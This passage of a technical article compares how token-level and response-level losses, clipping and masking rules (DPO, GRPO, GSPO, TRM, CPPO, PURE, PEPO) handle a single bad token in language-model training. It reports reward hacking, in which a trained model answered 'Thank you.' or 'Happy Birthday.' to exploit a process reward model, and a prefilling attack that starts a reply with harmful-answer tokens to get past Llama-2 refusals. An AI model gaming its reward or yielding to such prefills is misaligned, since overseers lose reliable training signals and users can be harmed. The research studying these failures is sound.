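The two sets of experiments are compatible because they used different labels. Yoon and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without swapping any labels, while Zhu and colleagues swapped 20 to 40 percent of theirs. When 40 percent of labels are wrong, 60 of every 100 pairs push a token in the right direction and 40 push it in the wrong one, so the net signal is a fifth of what correct labels would give. A weight of 5 on the decisive token would restore the signal to its full size but also make the random part of the gradient five times as large.

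Giving tokens less weight can also remove correct signal. Zhu and colleagues derive a condition under which their weights are guaranteed to reduce the error. When labels are swapped at random and fewer than half are wrong, this condition fails at the start of training because the weights remove more correct signal than noise. It holds later, once the model separates most of the correctly labelled pairs by a large enough margin.

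### What would tell the two apart

A token's probability and gradient size are not enough to determine how much weight it should get. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the direction of each token's gradient but leaves its size and the token's probability unchanged. A rule that uses only those two quantities will therefore give a token the same weight whether the pair is labeled correctly or backwards.

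PORT's rank difference changes sign when the labels are swapped, but only because PORT uses the model's own ranking as evidence about the label. That evidence has some value. Zhu and colleagues divided 128 pairs by how clearly the untrained model ranked the preferred response higher. A reward model's output matched the original label for 82.8 percent of the clearly ranked pairs and 59.4 percent of the others.

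But the assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong. If a model strongly favours the wrong dose, a correct label looks like an annotator's error. These are often the mistakes that safety training most needs to correct, so when the harm could be serious, it is better to have someone check a label the model disagrees with than to ignore it.

Several other kinds of information could separate the cases:

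| Check | Suggests noise | Suggests a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the token's probability with a second program | The extreme value disappears | It remains |
| Ask another annotator or consult a trusted source | The label turns out to be wrong | The label is confirmed |
| Replace only this token and judge the response again | The judgement stays the same | The judgement changes |
| Look for the same token in similar contexts | The pushes go in both directions | They go in the same direction |

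The replacement test is the most direct because it measures how much a token matters instead of how unusual it is. Some training data approximate this test by pairing a rejected response with a corrected version. Jiang and colleagues give extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two. Each of these tokens gets a weight of 1 + min(1/p, c), where p is the token's current probability and c is a fixed cap, and all other tokens keep a weight of 1. If p is 0.25 and the cap is above 4, the weight is 5.

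Locating the faulty token doesn't remove the need for a correct label. If an annotator marks the wrong dose as the better answer, comparing the two versions still identifies the dose token, but a weight of 5 then makes the push toward the wrong dose five times as strong. Using many pairs reduces the effect of random mistakes like this, but not of a false belief that the annotators share.

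## Clipping each token or the whole response in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker or reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Writing long responses is slow, so developers collect a large batch, split it into parts and update the model once on each part. After the first update, the current model differs from the old model that wrote the responses. Training corrects for this by weighting each sample by its **importance ratio**, the current model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's, so a sample that the current model would produce twice as often counts double. Some ratios become extreme as the models drift apart. Clipping limits the drift by making the objective flat once a ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction.

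The usual clipping rule comes from PPO (proximal policy optimization). For a token with ratio r, PPO maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and A is the advantage, a measure of how much better the result was than expected. If A is positive and ε is 0.2, the objective rises until r reaches 1.2 and is flat beyond that. If A is negative, it is flat below 0.8.

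The logarithm of the importance ratio is a log-ratio with the old model as the reference, so the flat region resembles the saturation of the log-sigmoid. In DPO, many good tokens can prevent the correction of one bad token, but when clipping comes after averaging, one extreme token can also stop training on thousands of ordinary ones.

### Two places to clip

GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the mean reward of all responses to the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, but GRPO clips each token's ratio separately:

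GRPO objective = (min(r₁A, clip(r₁)A) + … + min(rₙA, clip(rₙ)A)) / n.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed GSPO, which averages the log-ratios, exponentiates the result and clips once:

s = exp((log r₁ + … + log rₙ) / n)

GSPO objective = min(sA, clip(s)A).

GRPO is thus the per-step design, and GSPO is the sum-first design. Where clipping has no effect, GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, while GSPO weights every token in a response by the shared ratio s. Zheng and colleagues set GRPO's clipping range to 0.8–1.27 and GSPO's to 0.9997–1.0004. GSPO's range is much narrower because an average over thousands of tokens varies much less than a single token's ratio.

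Importance ratios are meant to correct an average over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token from each next-token distribution, so "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that its ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses. Since the reward is given to the whole response, the paper concludes that optimization should also treat the whole response as the unit.

But s isn't the importance ratio of the response either. If one token has a ratio of 900 and the other 4,095 have a ratio of 1, the response has become 900 times more probable, while s is only 1.0017. Zheng and colleagues divide the log of the ratio by length because a few tokens could otherwise make the ratio fluctuate dramatically. That is a good practical reason, but dividing by length gives up the exact correction that motivated the change.

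Critics object that a shared ratio hides which token caused the problem. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matters most in reasoning, where a few tokens determine the outcome, and *HISPO* (2026) makes a similar objection about the steps of a long solution. *ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that clipping whole responses discards many useful tokens.

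The complaint about waste is the stronger of the two. GRPO's ratios show only which tokens' probabilities have changed since the old model generated them, so they don't identify the token at fault either. Identifying it requires a separate advantage for each token. GSPO-token, a variant from Zheng and colleagues, allows this while still clipping the whole response.

### One spike in a short and a long response

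Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the current model gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900 and its logarithm is 6.8. Let the advantage be positive and every other ratio be 1. GRPO clips this token and trains on the rest, whatever the length of the response. In GSPO, the result depends on the length:

| Tokens in the response | Shift in the average log-ratio | Does GSPO clip the response? | Smallest single ratio that would clip it |
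|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0068 | yes | 1.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.0017 | yes | 5.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.00034 | no | about 3,000 |

The upper limit on the average is 0.0004, so GSPO clips any response with this spike that is shorter than about 17,000 tokens. Clipping the 4,096-token response removes 4,095 ordinary tokens from training because of one unusual token. The 20,000-token response isn't clipped, so GSPO raises the unusual token's probability further, with the same weight as every other token. A rule that masked a response based on its largest single-token divergence would catch the spike at any length.

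Small decreases across the other tokens can also offset the one token's increase. If the other tokens of the 4,096-token response had become 0.13 percent less probable on average, GSPO would not clip the response. GSPO is far stricter than GRPO about small changes spread across many tokens. It clips a response in which every token has become 0.05 percent more probable, while GRPO lets every token rise by 27 percent.

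Ordinary variation can also cause a response to be clipped. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured about 217,000 responses and found that the spread of the summed log-ratio is roughly 0.03 times the square root of the response's length. For 4,096 tokens, this gives a typical sum of 1.9, already above GSPO's limit of 1.6. For 20,000 tokens, the typical sum is 4.3 and the limit is 8. GSPO should therefore clip short responses more often than long ones, and Mao and colleagues observed this in training. A fixed limit on the undivided sum clipped long responses more often.

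Their method, FSPO, makes the limit grow with the square root of the response's length. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 49.8 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.0 for GSPO and 47.7 for GRPO. On a 1.7B model, the method with a fixed limit did slightly better than FSPO. With the constant of 0.03 that Mao and colleagues mention, FSPO's limit on the sum is 4.2 for 20,000 tokens, so it would clip the response that GSPO does not clip. Treating lengths equally makes the rule more sensitive to a single spike in a long response.

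### The sign of the advantage

Clipping acts only on ratios that have moved in the intended direction. If the advantage is negative, training should make the response less probable, so an upward spike is a move in the wrong direction and neither method clips it. The table gives the weights in a 4,096-token response in which one token has become 900 times more or less probable and the others haven't changed:

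| Advantage | Change in the one token | GRPO, that token | GRPO, each other token | GSPO, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 times more probable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive | 900 times less probable | 0.001 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Negative | 900 times more probable | 900 | 1 | 1.002 |
| Negative | 900 times less probable | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weight of 900 is the best argument for GSPO. In GRPO, this one token gets 18 percent of the total weight in the response, and nothing in the formula limits it. If the spike comes from rounding, or from a mixture-of-experts model routing to different experts, GRPO makes a very large update in response to noise. Mao and colleagues note that many implementations add a further cap for this case, known as dual-clip. GSPO needs no such cap for a single token in a response of this length.

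The last row resembles the earlier DPO example of a rejected response with one suppressed token. Once the probability of one token in the bad response has collapsed, GSPO stops lowering the probabilities of the other tokens, whereas GRPO continues to lower them.

The second row shows a weakness in GRPO. A token in a good response has become 900 times less probable, and its weight falls to 0.001 just when it most needs correction. A log-sigmoid applied to each token, with a beta of 1, would give it a weight of almost 1. GSPO gives it a weight of 0.998, but only if the other tokens leave the average below the limit. Neither method repairs the catastrophic token in the recurring example of one token at −10 and 99 at +0.2. The average there is 0.098, so GSPO clips the whole response, while GRPO gives the bad token a weight of 0.000045 and each good token 1.22.

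These effects last only until the next batch, when the current model generates new responses and every ratio starts again at 1. DPO keeps the same reference model throughout, so a saturated pair can stay saturated. In reinforcement learning, however, a token whose probability has collapsed will rarely appear in the new responses, so training has few chances to raise that probability again.

### More clipping and better training

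Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO and GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with four updates per batch. GSPO clipped about a hundred times the fraction of tokens that GRPO did, but reached better training accuracy and benchmark results with the same computation and number of prompts. They take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

Part of the difference in clipping comes from how tokens are counted, since clipping one response adds thousands of clipped tokens. The result shows that discarding many tokens needn't slow training, but not that those tokens were bad.

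On this model, about 10 percent of the experts that processed the same response changed after each update, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO converged normally only when the developers stored the old model's choice of experts and reused it. GSPO trained stably without this step. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could also tolerate rounding differences between programs. That is plausible for small errors that average out, but a single error of 6.8 would still cause most responses to be clipped.

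Later comparisons found a smaller advantage for GSPO or none. In four comparisons on dense Qwen3 models, two by Mao and colleagues and two by Min and colleagues, GSPO's average score ranged from 0.7 points below GRPO's to 1.1 points above it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sheng and colleagues measured 33.4 for GSPO and 33.2 for DAPO, which clips each token. But their runs lasted only 200 steps, and GSPO is mainly meant to keep long training stable. *ARLArena* (2026) did find that clipping whole responses was a key factor in stable training for agents that act over many turns.

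### Clipping matters more than the ratio's weight

In these formulas, the importance ratio multiplies the gradient and determines when clipping acts. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, separated these effects by removing the multiplication and keeping the clipping. On GSM8K with a 1.5B model, the clipped versions with and without the multiplication performed almost identically to GRPO, while a version with neither multiplication nor clipping collapsed.

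In a similar test of GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a range of 0.9994 to 1.0008, the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected, because the shared ratio normally stays so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes almost nothing. Any advantage GSPO has must therefore come mainly from which responses it clips. This weakens the argument about matching the correction to the reward.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues found the same in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), using Countdown, a task where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Removing the weight did little harm in GRPO, DAPO, GSPO or Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Removing the clipping destabilised GRPO, but it didn't destabilise Dr. GRPO within 300 steps.

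Clipping each token has the same effect as clipping the whole response if developers update the model only once per batch. The current and old models are then identical when training computes the gradient, so every ratio is 1 and neither method clips anything. In this setting, GRPO first improved and then collapsed.

Dropping the weight changes the push on tokens that have moved the wrong way. The collapsed token in a good response gets a push of 1 instead of 0.001, and the spike in a bad response gets 1 instead of 900. Another experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that these pushes help. When they clipped on both sides, which also removes the gradient from tokens that have moved too far in the wrong direction, training improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Restoring the gradient for the tokens furthest in the wrong direction, those with ratios below 0.4 in good responses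 or above 3 in bad ones, gave a better balance of speed and stability. This is the most direct evidence in reinforcement learning for keeping the gradient on tokens that have gone badly wrong, although it comes from one small model and one set of school mathematics problems.

### Adding spikes on purpose

In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how easily one token changes whether GSPO clips a response. They took 3,072 saved responses from one step of a training run on Qwen3-4B-Base. In each response, they increased the log-ratio of one random token by 16 times the standard deviation of that response's log-ratios. They then checked whether this switched clipping on or off, using the clipping range from the original GSPO experiments.

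An upward spike changed whether the response was clipped in 22.5 percent of cases, and a downward spike did so in 21.1 percent. An upward spike can clip a good response that was inside the range, or return a bad response to training after its average had fallen below the lower limit.

Li and colleagues also replaced the average with a robust estimate that gives less influence to extreme values. This reduced the share of changed decisions to 19.4 percent for upward spikes and 17.4 percent for downward ones. When they shifted a continuous run of 20 percent of the tokens upward, the robust estimate moved 87 percent less than the average, but the decision still changed in 48.0 percent of responses, compared with 47.6 percent for the average. GSPO's range is so narrow that even a much smaller error is often enough to cross a limit.

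The test shows that GSPO's clipping is sensitive to single tokens, but it does not show how often such spikes occur or how much damage they do. The spikes were artificial, no model was trained on the altered data, and the saved responses came from a run that used the robust estimate. In separate training runs, the robust estimate alone raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 points over GSPO. Half of that gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

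### Limiting the spike without losing the response

Several methods try to keep the ordinary tokens when one token spikes. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, a paper from the same Qwen team that developed GSPO, acknowledge that a few extreme tokens can make GSPO suppress a whole response. Their method, SAPO, gives each token the weight

4p(1 − p) · r, where p = σ(τ(r − 1)).

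The constant τ sets how fast the weight falls as the ratio moves away from 1. With τ at 1, a ratio of 1 gives a token a weight of 1, a ratio of 5 gives 0.35, and a ratio of 900 gives almost 0. This also holds for negative advantages, so the token with a ratio of 900 has almost no weight while the other tokens keep theirs. Gao and colleagues report that SAPO trained stably for longer than GSPO and GRPO and reached higher accuracy before it became unstable.

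*ARLArena* objects that SAPO still doesn't explicitly prevent a few extreme tokens from destabilising a long run. SAPO's formula limits each token's weight to about 1.6 when τ is 1, so any remaining instability probably isn't caused by the size of a single weight. One possible cause is that SAPO also gives almost no weight to a collapsed token in a good response, so the update does little to correct it.

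Min and colleagues mix each token's ratio with the shared ratio and clip the two separately before adding them. If the two ratios are mixed equally and the advantage is positive, the spike in the 4,096-token response gets no weight and the other tokens keep half of theirs, whereas they would get none under GSPO. The paper presents separate clipping as a way to stop outliers from dominating an update, but when the advantage is negative, the formula uses the unclipped mixture, in which the spike still has a weight of about 450.

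GMPO comes closest to reversing only the order of clipping and averaging. It clips each token's ratio and then takes the geometric mean, which without clipping would equal GSPO's ratio. With a token limit of 1.27 and a positive advantage, the spike would move the average log-ratio by 0.00006 instead of 0.0017. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps this order but replaces the hard clip with a smooth function. Results for GMPO are mixed. On a 1.7B model, Min and colleagues measured averages of 42.3 for GMPO and 39.3 for GSPO. On four models from 1.7B to 30B, Sheng and colleagues found that GMPO scored from 0.9 points below GSPO to 0.4 points above it.

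CISPO, a simpler change, caps each token's ratio but keeps the token's gradient, so a spike continues to train at a limited weight. It beat GSPO on all four models, by 2.1 to 7.7 points. ESPO, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, groups tokens by how uncertain the model was and clips each group separately, so a spike can remove only its own group. ESPO scored at most 1.4 points higher than CISPO. A cap on each token, without any shared ratio, therefore gave most of ESPO's advantage over GSPO.

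## Judging a response by its worst token or step

When a response is scored by its lowest token score, good tokens can't make up for a bad one, because improving any other token leaves the lowest score unchanged. For quantities where high values are bad, such as the divergence between two models, the maximum is used instead. Applying a log-sigmoid to each token is less strict, since good tokens can still offset a bad one to a limited extent.

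### From the average to the minimum

A soft minimum lies between the average and the lowest score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use a weighted average in which lower scores get more weight. Applied to token scores, it is

soft minimum = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where wᵢ = exp(−zᵢ/T) / (exp(−z₁/T) + … + exp(−zₙ/T)).

The constant T is called the temperature. When T is very large, all weights are nearly equal and the result is the average. As T approaches zero, the lowest score takes all the weight. For the recurring example of one token at −10 and 99 at +0.2:

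| Temperature | Weight of the bad token | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.01 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −6.2 |
| 1 | 0.996 | −9.96 |
| Near zero | 1 | −10 |

Whether a temperature counts as low depends on how far apart the scores are. A temperature of 1 gives nearly the minimum here, but it would give nearly the average if the scores differed by only 0.1.

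The minimum barely reflects small errors spread across many tokens. If all 100 tokens score −0.1, the total is −10, but the average, the soft minimum and the minimum are all −0.1.

### Why the largest divergence matters

In reinforcement learning, the exact importance ratio of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. This product fluctuates wildly, so training uses an approximation that adds the ratios instead. The approximation is accurate only while the old and current models stay close. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on the approximation's error.

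The bounds depend on how close the two models are, measured by the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Let δ be the largest divergence at any position, after any text the models could produce. The error at one position is at most the product of two factors: how much the changed choice of token can alter the expected reward, and how much the changes at earlier positions have altered which texts precede it. The limit on the first factor has to hold even for texts that the old model rarely wrote but the new model may write often. An average divergence over the old model's responses can't guarantee this, so every bound includes δ.

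One of them, for responses of n tokens, is

error ≤ 2n · √(δ · D),

where D is the expected total divergence over a response. With 4,096 tokens, a δ of 0.0001 and a D of 0.01, this gives 8.2. The classical bound, which grows with the square of the length, gives 1,677 for the same δ, and the tightest bound in the paper gives 4.1. Li and colleagues call the classical figure vacuous because the reward can't exceed 1. By that standard 4.1 is vacuous too, although smaller divergences would bring it below 1.

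Could one control D alone and let δ take care of itself? A short proof shows that this fails:

1. Suppose the models agree completely except after one particular text, where the divergence is 1.
2. Suppose the old model produces that text with probability p.
3. Then δ is 1, while the expected total divergence D is p.
4. Making p smaller brings D as close to zero as one likes, but δ remains 1.

So a limit on the expected total doesn't imply any limit on the largest divergence. The total in this proof is an average over many responses, most of which never contain the troublesome text. Within a single response, the sum limits the largest term, because divergences are never negative and so can't cancel as log-ratios can. But that limit is weak, since an average of 0.001 over 4,096 tokens still allows a divergence of 4.1 at one of them.

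### Separate limits for spikes and drift

Trust Region Masking (TRM) drops a whole response from the update if the largest divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. A second version uses the average divergence over the response, and a third applies both limits. TRM compares the full next-token distributions, so it can detect a large change even if the probability of the token the old model wrote barely changed.

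Such jumps can occur when a mixture-of-experts model routes a token to different experts. Li and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability is 0.9 in the program that writes the responses and 0.001 in the program that trains on them. They put the importance ratio at about 900, but they define it as the new probability divided by the old, which makes it about 1/900. The KL divergence in this example is at least 5.9, far above any limit they use.

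The experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, using different programs for writing and for training. The outcomes were:

| Limit on the largest divergence | Limit on the average divergence | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | stable |
| none | 0.001 | stable |
| 0.1 | none | failed |
| none | 0.002 | failed |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | stable |

Arithmetic for a 4,096-token response may explain why each loose limit failed on its own. A maximum of 0.1 per token allows a total of 410. An average of 0.002 limits the total to 8.2 but allows all of it to fall on one token. The jump from 0.9 to 0.001 adds 0.0014 to the average, enough to exceed the strict average limit but not the loose one. Together, the loose limits keep every token at or below 0.1 and allow only about 80 to reach it.

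This is the clearest evidence so far that concentrated and diffuse errors need separate limits. The results with strict limits show that one criterion can be enough if it is tight, so the practical gain from using two is looser limits on each. The evidence comes from one model, judged by its training curves and its scores on the small AIME 2025 benchmark.

### What masking doesn't guarantee

The bounds hold only if the divergence is at most δ after every text the models could reach, in which case TRM never rejects anything. If the divergence exceeds δ anywhere, the bounds don't apply, and dropping some responses doesn't restore them, because the two models are as far apart as before. Li and colleagues say this and describe two more modest uses for masking. It removes the most destructive updates, and the share of accepted responses is a test of the assumption. They recommend keeping that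 share above 70 percent.

The test can miss a large divergence if it occurs only in rare text, as their proof shows. If that text turns up once in a million responses, every response passes in nearly every batch, even though the largest divergence is 1. They also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't need the assumption, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses and other terms from the promised improvement.

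TRM is also biased against long responses, because they contain more tokens that could exceed the limit. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, TRM accepts 90 percent of 1,000-token responses, 66 percent of 4,096-token ones and 14 percent of 20,000-token ones. This is a drawback for training on reasoning, where hard problems often need long solutions.

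To fix this, Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the response. The simplest takes the mean distance of the importance ratios from 1 and rejects the response if this exceeds a limit between 0.03 and 0.10. But averaging can again hide a single extreme ratio, especially one near 0. In a 4,096-token response, one ratio of 900 adds 0.22 to the mean and triggers a rejection. One ratio of 1/900 adds only 0.0002, so a token whose probability has collapsed has almost no effect on the result.

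### Tighter limits at the start of a response

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object that a maximum and an average both ignore the order of the tokens. Changing a token alters the context of every token after it, so earlier changes affect more of the response. Their version of the error bound weights the divergence at each position in proportion to the number of tokens that follow. A large divergence at the start can still pass a limit on the average over the whole response if the later divergences are small enough.

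Their method, CPPO, measures divergence by total variation, which is half the summed absolute differences between the two sets of next-token probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. It sets two limits:

- The limit on each token starts at a fixed value and loosens towards the end. For Qwen3-1.7B it rises from 0.15 to about 0.19.
- A cumulative budget grows by a small amount per token, 0.015 for the same model. Once earlier tokens have overspent it, the limit on the next token shrinks.

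If each of the first ten tokens diverges by 0.02, the limit for the eleventh falls from 0.15 to about 0.10, and if each diverges by 0.03, it falls to about zero. CPPO removes tokens over the limit from the update individually, so the rest of the response still counts. It always keeps updates that bring a token's ratio back towards 1.

The budget lets low divergence on early tokens offset high divergence on later ones, but not the reverse. After 1,000 tokens without any divergence, about 110 tokens in a row could each reach a divergence of 0.15 before the budget tightened.

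The table gives the best average score on three years of AIME problems within a fixed training period. DPPO applies the same limit to every token and has no budget.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| TRM, largest divergence | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM, average divergence | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
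| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

TRM with the maximum did worse than TRM with the average on all four models, and by 29 points on the largest. That model is a mixture of experts, and its responses could run to about 16,000 tokens, twice the limit for the others. Both should make rejections more common, so the bias against long responses is a plausible cause. However, Mao and colleagues don't report how many responses TRM rejected.

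TRM with both limits together, at the loose values of 0.1 and 0.002, only matched DPPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Separate limits for spikes and drift may therefore keep training stable without giving the best results. This control leaves some doubt about the reason, because TRM drops whole responses whereas CPPO drops single tokens. The comparison between CPPO and DPPO is cleaner, as both drop single tokens and measure divergence in the same way. On Qwen3-1.7B, the position-dependent limit and the budget each beat DPPO on its own, and shuffling the position-dependent limits among tokens did worse than keeping them in order.

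The argument for strict limits on early tokens is about keeping the training signal accurate and has little to do with harm. A destructive flag at the end of a shell command has few tokens after it, so CPPO gives it the loosest limit.

### Valuing a chain of reasoning by its lowest step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can supply what a label for the whole response lacks. Developers have long used the lowest step score to choose the best of many finished solutions, on the view that one wrong step ruins a proof. In training, however, reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Cheng and colleagues blame this mismatch for the poor record of process rewards in training and replace the sum with a minimum. Their method, PURE, multiplies each step's reward by its soft-minimum weight and leaves the rest of the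 training code unchanged:

new reward of step i = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)).

The new rewards add up to the soft minimum. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its reward and all the others drop to zero. Every step up to and including the worst one then receives the worst step's reward as credit, and later steps receive none.

In one real response from training, the first three steps plan a solution and the next six carry it out, with mistakes. The credits below use a temperature of 1:

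| Step | Reward | Credit under the sum | Credit under the soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum for this failed solution is 2.54. Training on it would make the planning steps more probable and the steps that attempt the calculation less probable, so the model would learn to plan without solving anything. The soft minimum gives every step negative credit, the most negative at step 5, where the first mistake occurs. At the temperature of 0.1 that PURE uses in training, the soft minimum is −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

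On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25 when it used the sum. By step 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the soft minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3. Training with rewards based only on checking the final answer reached 48.3, and took about three times as many steps as the soft minimum to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

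Using process rewards throughout and also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems gave the best average score, 53.3. But almost all of that lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5 and each kind of reward alone scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged between 45.3 and 46.0.

The collapse doesn't prove that compensation was the cause, because a sum also differs from a minimum in scale. The sum of step rewards grows with the number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single reward. Training with the average would separate the two explanations, but Cheng and colleagues don't report such a run.

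Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With process rewards alone, the true success rate fell sharply at training step 270 while the process score kept rising. The model had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step only from what precedes it, so it gave these empty openings high scores even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum makes this flaw easier to exploit in one respect, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which favors very short responses. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main experiment.

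### The order matters for a minimum too

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) takes a minimum over models instead of tokens. Its method, PEPO, trains several copies of a model on separate parts of the preference data, each with a loss close to DPO's, and scores each answer by the lowest score any copy gives it. An error that one copy learned from its part of the data therefore has little influence.

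The minimum can come before or after the sum over tokens. Suppose two copies give these log-ratios to a two-token response:

| | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Copy B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower of the two | −4 | −1 | |

Adding first and then taking the lower total gives −1, while taking the lower value at each token and then adding gives −5. The second result can never be higher than the first, because the lowest value at each token is at most any given copy's value there. The sum of the lowest values is therefore at most every copy's total, including the lowest total. Barla and colleagues use this inequality to extend their guarantee from whole responses to single tokens.

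The per-token version also takes much less compute. At each step, it takes the lowest probability that any copy gives to each possible token and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one copy gives "5" a probability of 0.90 and "50" a probability of 0.05, the other gives them 0.50 and 0.45, and both give the remaining 0.05 to a third token. Averaging the copies would give "50" a probability of 0.25, but taking the minimum and rescaling gives it about 0.08.

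Rescaling the probabilities of whole responses would require summing over every possible response. PEPO instead draws a response from one copy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the response is under another copy. The acceptance rate fell towards zero as the copies trained for longer. Generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU with this version, compared with 1.25 hours for the per-token version. The per-token version won 76.1 percent of comparisons with the initial model on Llama and 87.2 percent on Mistral, while the better of two rival methods won 70.7 percent on Llama and 82.8 percent on Mistral.

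These results support caution where models disagree, but they don't show that PEPO stops good tokens from compensating for a bad one. PEPO takes the minimum probability across the copies at each token, then multiplies these minimums together. If all the copies make the same mistake, good tokens can still outweigh it.

### What worst-case scoring costs

A minimum depends on a single score, which may be wrong. Suppose PURE's reward model had misread the correct step 4 in the example above and scored it −0.90 instead of 0.90. The average over the nine steps would fall from 0.28 to 0.08. The minimum would fall from −0.70 to −0.90, and step 4 would become the worst step. Under an exact minimum, steps 1 to 4 would each be credited with −0.90, and the real mistakes at steps 5 and 7 would be credited with zero because they come after step 4.

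Noise distorts the minimum more in longer responses. If every token score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 100 noise values is typically about −2.5 and the lowest of 10,000 about −3.9. Over the same range, the standard deviation of the average noise falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Judged by its minimum, a flawless long response will therefore look worse than a flawless short one, and a real fault has to be larger than the noise for the minimum to pick it out.

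The other drawback is that a response's remaining faults go uncorrected. If a response contains two wrong doses, with scores of −10 and −9, a loss on the minimum trains only on the one at −10 until its score rises above −9. TRM corrects even less, since a rejected response contributes nothing to the update.

A higher temperature reduces both problems. At a temperature of 1, the two wrong doses would get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Cheng and colleagues tried three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, and the benchmark average was 42.8 at 0.01, 45.6 at 0.1 and 42.8 at 1. This fits the idea that the best setting is softer than a strict minimum, but the evidence is thin. The scores for 0.1 are identical on every benchmark to the paper's scores for a separate run without any checked answers, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

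## What this means for safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, often using DPO with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The result can look like compensation, with a large change on a few tokens and very little change on the rest. But the order of summing and nonlinearity explains only part of this pattern, and a per-step loss fixes only part of it.

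### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, using harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. The KL divergence between their next-token distributions was high at the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues called this **shallow safety alignment**.

Refusals tend to open in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and such openings reduce harmful output even without safety training. The base model, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful output for 68.6 percent of the requests, but for only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore do well on a safety test by learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

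The weakness shows when a reply begins differently. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1 percent of the time when its reply was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time when it was started with the first 40.

A sum-first loss allows such a shallow change because a very improbable first token is enough to saturate it, as in the earlier example of a rejected response with one suppressed token.

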